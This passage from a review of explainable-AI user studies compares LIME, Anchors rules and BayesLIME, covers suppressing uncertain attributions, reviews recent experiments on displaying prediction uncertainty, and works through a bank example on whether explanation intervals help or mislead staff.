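| | Seconds per prediction | 13.9 | 11.1 | 3.7 | – | – |

Students with rules made fewer predictions than students with LIME, but their predictions were usually right. Students with LIME were slightly more accurate in two of the six comparisons, after one explanation in the reoffending task and after two in the income task. For the first photograph, students answered far more of the questions after a LIME explanation than before, but a smaller share of their answers were right, which shows misplaced trust.

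The students' caution with rules meant that they got fewer cases right. Multiplying the first two measures gives a rough estimate of the share of all cases they predicted correctly, and by this estimate LIME users did better in all six comparisons. With one explanation on the income data, LIME users predicted about 61 per cent of cases correctly and 28 per cent wrongly, while Anchors users predicted 43 per cent correctly and none wrongly. In this example, rules are the better choice only if a wrong prediction does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. A loan officer who has to explain a refusal to an applicant would probably accept fewer right predictions to avoid wrong ones, but someone making quick, low-stakes guesses might not.

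In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred rules, and 24 thought they would be more accurate with them. The two who expected to do better with LIME had been more accurate with rules.

The study is good evidence that people can recognise which cases a rule covers. It can't show how much of the benefit comes from clear coverage, because it is also easier for a student to check a rule's few conditions than to add up LIME's weights. The researchers could have separated the two effects by giving another group LIME explanations that clearly stated which cases they covered. They also didn't test changing only the stated precision and coverage figures, so the study doesn't show whether people use those numbers.

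The samples were also small, with about 13 students contributing to each explanation's result, because each student saw only one method per dataset. The study tested whether students knew when a good explanation applied. It included no deliberately misleading rules, so it did not test whether students would reject a bad explanation.

### Choosing explanations by their uncertainty

Slack and colleagues ran a user study of BayesLIME. They used its uncertainty to choose which explanations to test but did not show participants the credible intervals.

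A user study compared LIME and BayesLIME on 15 images of handwritten digits that a neural network had classified correctly. Each image was explained using seven numbers of perturbations, from about 3 to about 3,200. The study kept the LIME explanation with the best fidelity and the BayesLIME explanation whose error term had the highest density at zero. The regions that each chosen explanation ranked as most important were then hidden, and 31 students and researchers with a computer-science background were asked to guess the digit. A higher error rate means a better explanation, because the digit should be hard to recognise without its important regions.

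Participants guessed wrongly 25.7 per cent of the time for LIME and 30.7 per cent for BayesLIME. The p-value was 0.028 in a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper also gives a standard error of 0.003 for both error rates, but that and the p-value can't both be right, because the five-point gap would then be about twelve times its standard error.

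The result suggests that BayesLIME's score is slightly better than fidelity for choosing between explanations. This may be because choosing by fidelity can favour explanations based on very few perturbations, which a surrogate can fit easily. The score that Slack and colleagues used also mainly measures how well the surrogate fits, so the study doesn't show that explanations with narrower intervals are better.

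Another weakness of the test is that people and the network may recognise digits differently. An explainer that always highlighted the strokes people find most distinctive would do well even if the network relied on something else. *Uncertainty in XAI* (2024), a review of how researchers model uncertainty and how people perceive it, concludes that such masking experiments can't provide direct evidence that explanations or their uncertainty are useful. Slack and colleagues themselves leave it to future work to find out whether uncertainty estimates can help calibrate users' trust.

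### Showing the uncertainty of an attribution

In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) ran the closest test of displaying explanation uncertainty. The uncertainty they studied comes from measurement error in the input. If a wine's alcohol content might be one percentage point higher or lower than the reading, the attribution for alcohol is uncertain too. They sampled many possible readings, calculated the attribution for each and showed the spread as a violin plot, a shape that is widest at the most likely values. Unlike a BayesLIME interval, this spread does not shrink as the explainer uses more perturbations.

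Because some people dislike uncertainty, Wang and colleagues also tried suppressing it. They add a penalty to LIME's fitting formula:

$$\sum_z\pi_x(z)\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_i\sigma_i^2w_i^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the surrogate's weight for feature $i$, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that feature's measurement error, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The larger the measurement error, the more the penalty shrinks the weight. In one explanation of a wine's quality score, the attributions changed like this:

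| Feature | Ordinary attribution | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (uncertain) | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Vinegar taint (uncertain) | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| pH | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Sulphates | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Sulphur dioxide | +0.9 | +1.4 |

In one user study, participants made decisions with ordinary explanations, with the uncertainty shown, with it suppressed, and with a combination of the two. Showing the uncertainty improved understanding and trust but took participants more time and did not improve their decisions. But participants who were more tolerant of uncertainty made decisions closer to the model's when they saw the uncertainty. Suppressing it raised trust, confidence and the quality of decisions.

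Whether suppressing uncertain features in an explanation makes trust more appropriate depends on what the user wants to know. Someone judging a wine from an unreliable alcohol reading has good reason to give alcohol less weight. But the explanation would mislead someone who wants to know how the model works, because the model still relies on alcohol as much as before. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and propose adding the penalty to the model's training instead, so that the model itself relies less on uncertain features.

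They also report that suppression can make explanations more faithful, but their measure is biased towards suppression. It compares the surrogate's output for a noisy reading with the model's output for the original reading, so a surrogate scores well if noise doesn't affect its output. A surrogate that always repeated the model's original output and gave every feature an attribution of zero would get a perfect score.

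### Recent experiments with uncertain predictions

*Uncertainty in XAI* reported in 2024 a lack of studies showing people the uncertainty of an explanation. More recent experiments mostly show the uncertainty of a prediction instead, and their results are mixed.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI. Some got an explanation of its uncertainty, some got an explanation of its verdict, and some got none. Their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively, with no significant difference (p = 0.652). The groups also did not differ in how much they said they relied on the AI. Confidence did fall by 0.2 to 0.4 points when the AI's certainty was low. Explaining the uncertainty therefore seems to have had little effect on how people responded to it, at least by their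 own reports.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied whether people replace their own answer to a question with an AI's when given the choice. The AI's stated confidence only weakly predicted whether they switched. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. People can check cited evidence for themselves, but not a confidence figure.

Experts can also follow wrong predictions despite seeing uncertainty scores. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts who could see the scores judged a model's classifications of blood cells. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. After they were shown explanations of the uncertainty, their confidence rose for correct predictions and fell for wrong ones with high uncertainty. The paper claims no such improvement for wrong predictions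 with low uncertainty, which are the errors that a display of uncertainty is least able to reveal. The study had only five experts and no group without scores, so it can't show whether the scores themselves helped.

Displaying uncertainty can also make people less confident without making them better at the task. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) compared forecasts with and without an uncertainty display. Participants were less confident in their decisions with the display (p = 0.011), and it frustrated them. Adding the forecasts' past performance did not significantly change confidence or trust. The drop in confidence may be appropriate, since people should be less sure when a forecast is uncertain. But confidence was not significantly related to task performance, so there is no sign that confidence fell mainly where decisions were poor.

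The effect of an explanation can also depend on what else people know. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations that gave a range of values instead of a single value. For a refused loan, the explanation might be that any credit score from 690 to 720 would have led to approval. The range describes the model's behaviour and is not an error bar. People relied on the AI more with ranges than with no explanation, while single values had no significant effect. When the researchers hid key features, this difference disappeared because every group relied on the AI in most cases. More reliance is an improvement only if it occurs mainly when the AI is right.

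Studies of people's attitudes are generally more positive. In *The effect of explainable AI and uncertainty quantification* (2025), explanations and uncertainty measures made medical AI seem more usable to 131 medical students in Singapore and China. Like the refused-loan study, this one doesn't show that participants would use the AI more accurately.

### Could a narrow interval do harm?

A narrow interval can make a bad explanation look reliable. In the earlier fraud example, it might make a loan officer more certain that the model ignores the only two features it uses. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) argues that an explanation can help people decide which predictions to trust only if it is sensitive to the uncertainty of the prediction. Similarly, an interval can help people decide which explanations to trust only if it tends to be wider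 for bad ones. Intervals are wider when an explanation is based on too few samples, but not necessarily when the surrogate fits the model poorly.

Leaving out the interval is also a problem, because a loan officer can't tell a stable explanation from one that would give different reasons on the next run. Whether showing intervals helps overall depends on how common each problem is. Suppose that 700 of a bank's 1,000 explanations are good, 200 have so much sampling error that their main reasons are unreliable, and 100 have little sampling error but come from surrogates that don't fit the model. Without intervals, staff trust 80 per cent of each kind. With intervals, they reject every explanation with a wide interval and trust 95 per cent of the rest.

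| Explanations | Trusted without intervals | Trusted with intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 700 good | 560 | 665 |
| 200 with large sampling error | 160 | 0 |
| 100 from surrogates that don't fit | 80 | 95 |
| Bad explanations trusted | 240 | 95 |

The intervals make staff trust more of the ill-fitting surrogates, but they still reduce misplaced trust overall. In general, if staff trust a share $t$ of explanations without intervals and a share $t'$ of those with narrow intervals, showing intervals reduces misplaced trust when

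$$t\,N>(t'-t)\,B$$

where $N$ is the number of explanations with large sampling error and $B$ is the number from surrogates that don't fit. With 80 and 95 per cent, intervals help unless there are more than about five ill-fitting surrogates for every noisy explanation.

If the bank's model takes little compute to run, the bank can draw enough samples to make sampling error negligible, so $N$ is close to zero and almost every interval is narrow. The intervals would no longer help staff tell good explanations from bad ones, and could only increase trust in both. Showing how well the surrogate fits would be more useful. If the model takes a lot of compute to run, sampling error is harder to remove, so the case for showing both the interval and the fit is stronger.

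More numbers also take longer to read, as the extra time in Wang and colleagues' study suggests. *Uncertainty in XAI* warns that overly complex uncertainty information could confuse people and leave them unable to decide. A bank could instead show a short warning when the fit is poor or the order of the main reasons is unclear, and keep the full figures for staff who want them.

The figures of 80 and 95 per cent are invented, and none of these experiments measured how much a narrow interval increases trust in a surrogate that doesn't fit. Researchers could test this by showing people explanations of the fraud model and of a model that a linear surrogate fits well. Participants would see intervals, a fit score, both or neither, and then predict what the model would do if one feature changed. If intervals made people more confident about the fraud model without making their predictions more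 accurate, that would be direct evidence of harm.
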